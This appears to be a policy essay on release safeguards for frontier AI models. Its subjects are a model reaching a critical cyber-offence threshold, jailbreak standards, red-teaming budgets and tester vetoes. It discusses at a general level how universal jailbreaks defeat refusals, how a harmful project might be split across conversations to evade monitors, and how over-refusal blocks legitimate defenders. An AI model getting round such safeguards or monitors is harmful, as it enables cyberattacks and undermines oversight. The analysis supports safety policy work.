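On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that test, Astra found two more flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

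OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, it trained the model to refuse more cyber requests, with an even stricter limit for accounts it considered risky. Its monitors could also compare a high-risk user's separate conversations, which should make it harder to split a harmful project between them.

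The restricted and public versions appear to be the same model with different safeguards, because OpenAI distinguishes them by access and configuration. If so, the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and a universal jailbreak could unlock some of them. The main benefit of having two versions is that OpenAI can block more borderline requests from the public while giving trusted defenders another way to do their work. The stricter blocking still hinders defenders outside the trusted group. OpenAI warned that its checks might stop legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity.

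OpenAI required its safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out attacks on well-protected systems or developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical ones. This requirement states clearly what the safeguards must prevent, but not how often they may fail. The company also announced that the safeguards were sufficient while new red-teaming was still under way, though it could have changed its mind before launch. Its later system card reported tests against previously discovered jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks. Both are useful, but neither measures how long an adaptive outside expert would need to get past the safeguards.

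### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has proposed a much simpler requirement. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in its catalogue should reliably make a model give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that other companies already use, so a developer that fails can't argue that the problem is beyond current technology.

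*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need more testing. Testing models against it before release would also be practical, because FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 cost only a few thousand dollars in model fees. If release had depended on meeting the standard, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have failed, and their developers would have had to improve them first.

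Rohin Shah's objection that jailbreaks differ in severity applies to the standard too, since a model could fail for giving out material that is easy to find elsewhere. Timm and colleagues reply that any universal jailbreak in these areas suggests that the safeguards need to improve. This is reasonable for a minimum requirement, because a company that can't stop well-known attacks on harmless material probably can't stop them on dangerous material either.

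A more serious criticism is that the standard is too easy to pass. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which according to The Cognitive Revolution was deliberate, but a company might still advertise a pass as proof of security. Developers could also train their models on the catalogue without making them much safer against new attacks. Some of that training is desirable for a minimum standard, though, because criminals can find the same techniques.

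A government that adopts the standard should also limit false positives in each area. Otherwise, developers could meet it by blocking legitimate requests from doctors, chemists and security staff.

### One universal jailbreak as a bar to release

A stricter rule would forbid release whenever any tester found a universal jailbreak. These jailbreaks matter most for severe misuse, and a company would find it harder to argue its way around this rule than around a promise to minimise risk sufficiently.

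However, given the record Davies describes, the rule would have blocked the release of almost every recent frontier model. It would treat a model whose safeguards were broken in ten minutes the same as one whose safeguards took weeks to break, so a developer would gain nothing from improving its safeguards unless it could make them perfect.

A rule that cancels a release whenever testers find a universal jailbreak would reward companies for testing less. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of finding one in each hour of testing. A developer that bought ten hours would pass 82% of the time, while one that bought 100 hours would pass only 13% of the time. Companies would also have reasons to hire weaker testers, give them less access or argue for a narrower definition of "universal".

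A better rule would specify the red-teaming effort in advance. For example, a developer might have to show that several independent teams, using ordinary access and adaptive attacks, could not find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours each. Teams with inside information could search for longer, and the developer would have to repair what they found and explain any remaining risk. The developer should base the number of hours on an estimate of how long attackers would persist, how soon it would catch them and how much harm they could do.

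This rule would still allow some harmful releases, because a safeguard that survives 100 hours of attack may fail in the next hour. It would at least stop the release of models whose safeguards capable people can break in an afternoon, and it would give companies a reason to pay for thorough tests.

### Whether testers should have a veto

How well even a good rule works depends on who applies it. A developer earns money from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if the safeguards fail. OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release that the chief executive wants, and outside testers have even less power. Supporters of an independent veto argue that people without a commercial interest should decide whether a serious failure has been repaired.

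Testers know how they broke the safeguard but may know much less about the consequences. They usually can't say how many people would try the attack, what help attackers could get from rival models or how many software flaws defenders would fix with the new model. They might also become too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster they had allowed but would seldom notice the benefits lost when they stopped a model.

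In the United States, a veto might also reduce testing, because developers give CAISI early access voluntarily and some might stop if its staff could cancel a launch. A government veto would also carry political risks. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it is to judge such a decision when officials don't publish the evidence. But it also shows that the government can already take a model off the market without an agreed standard for broken safeguards. Defining a limited veto power in advance could make the government's decisions more predictable.

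One option is to let independent testers delay a release for up to 30 days if they show that the safeguards fail a requirement the developer published before testing began. During that time, the developer would repair the weakness and let the testers try again. If the developer and testers still disagreed, the developer could release the model only after publishing its reasons and the testers' objections, without the details of the attack.

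The company would still decide whether to release the model, so a determined chief executive could release a dangerous one. For the few models whose failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator would need the power to extend the hold, and the company would need a quick way to appeal. The law would also have to make testing compulsory for those models, because developers could otherwise avoid the test by refusing access.
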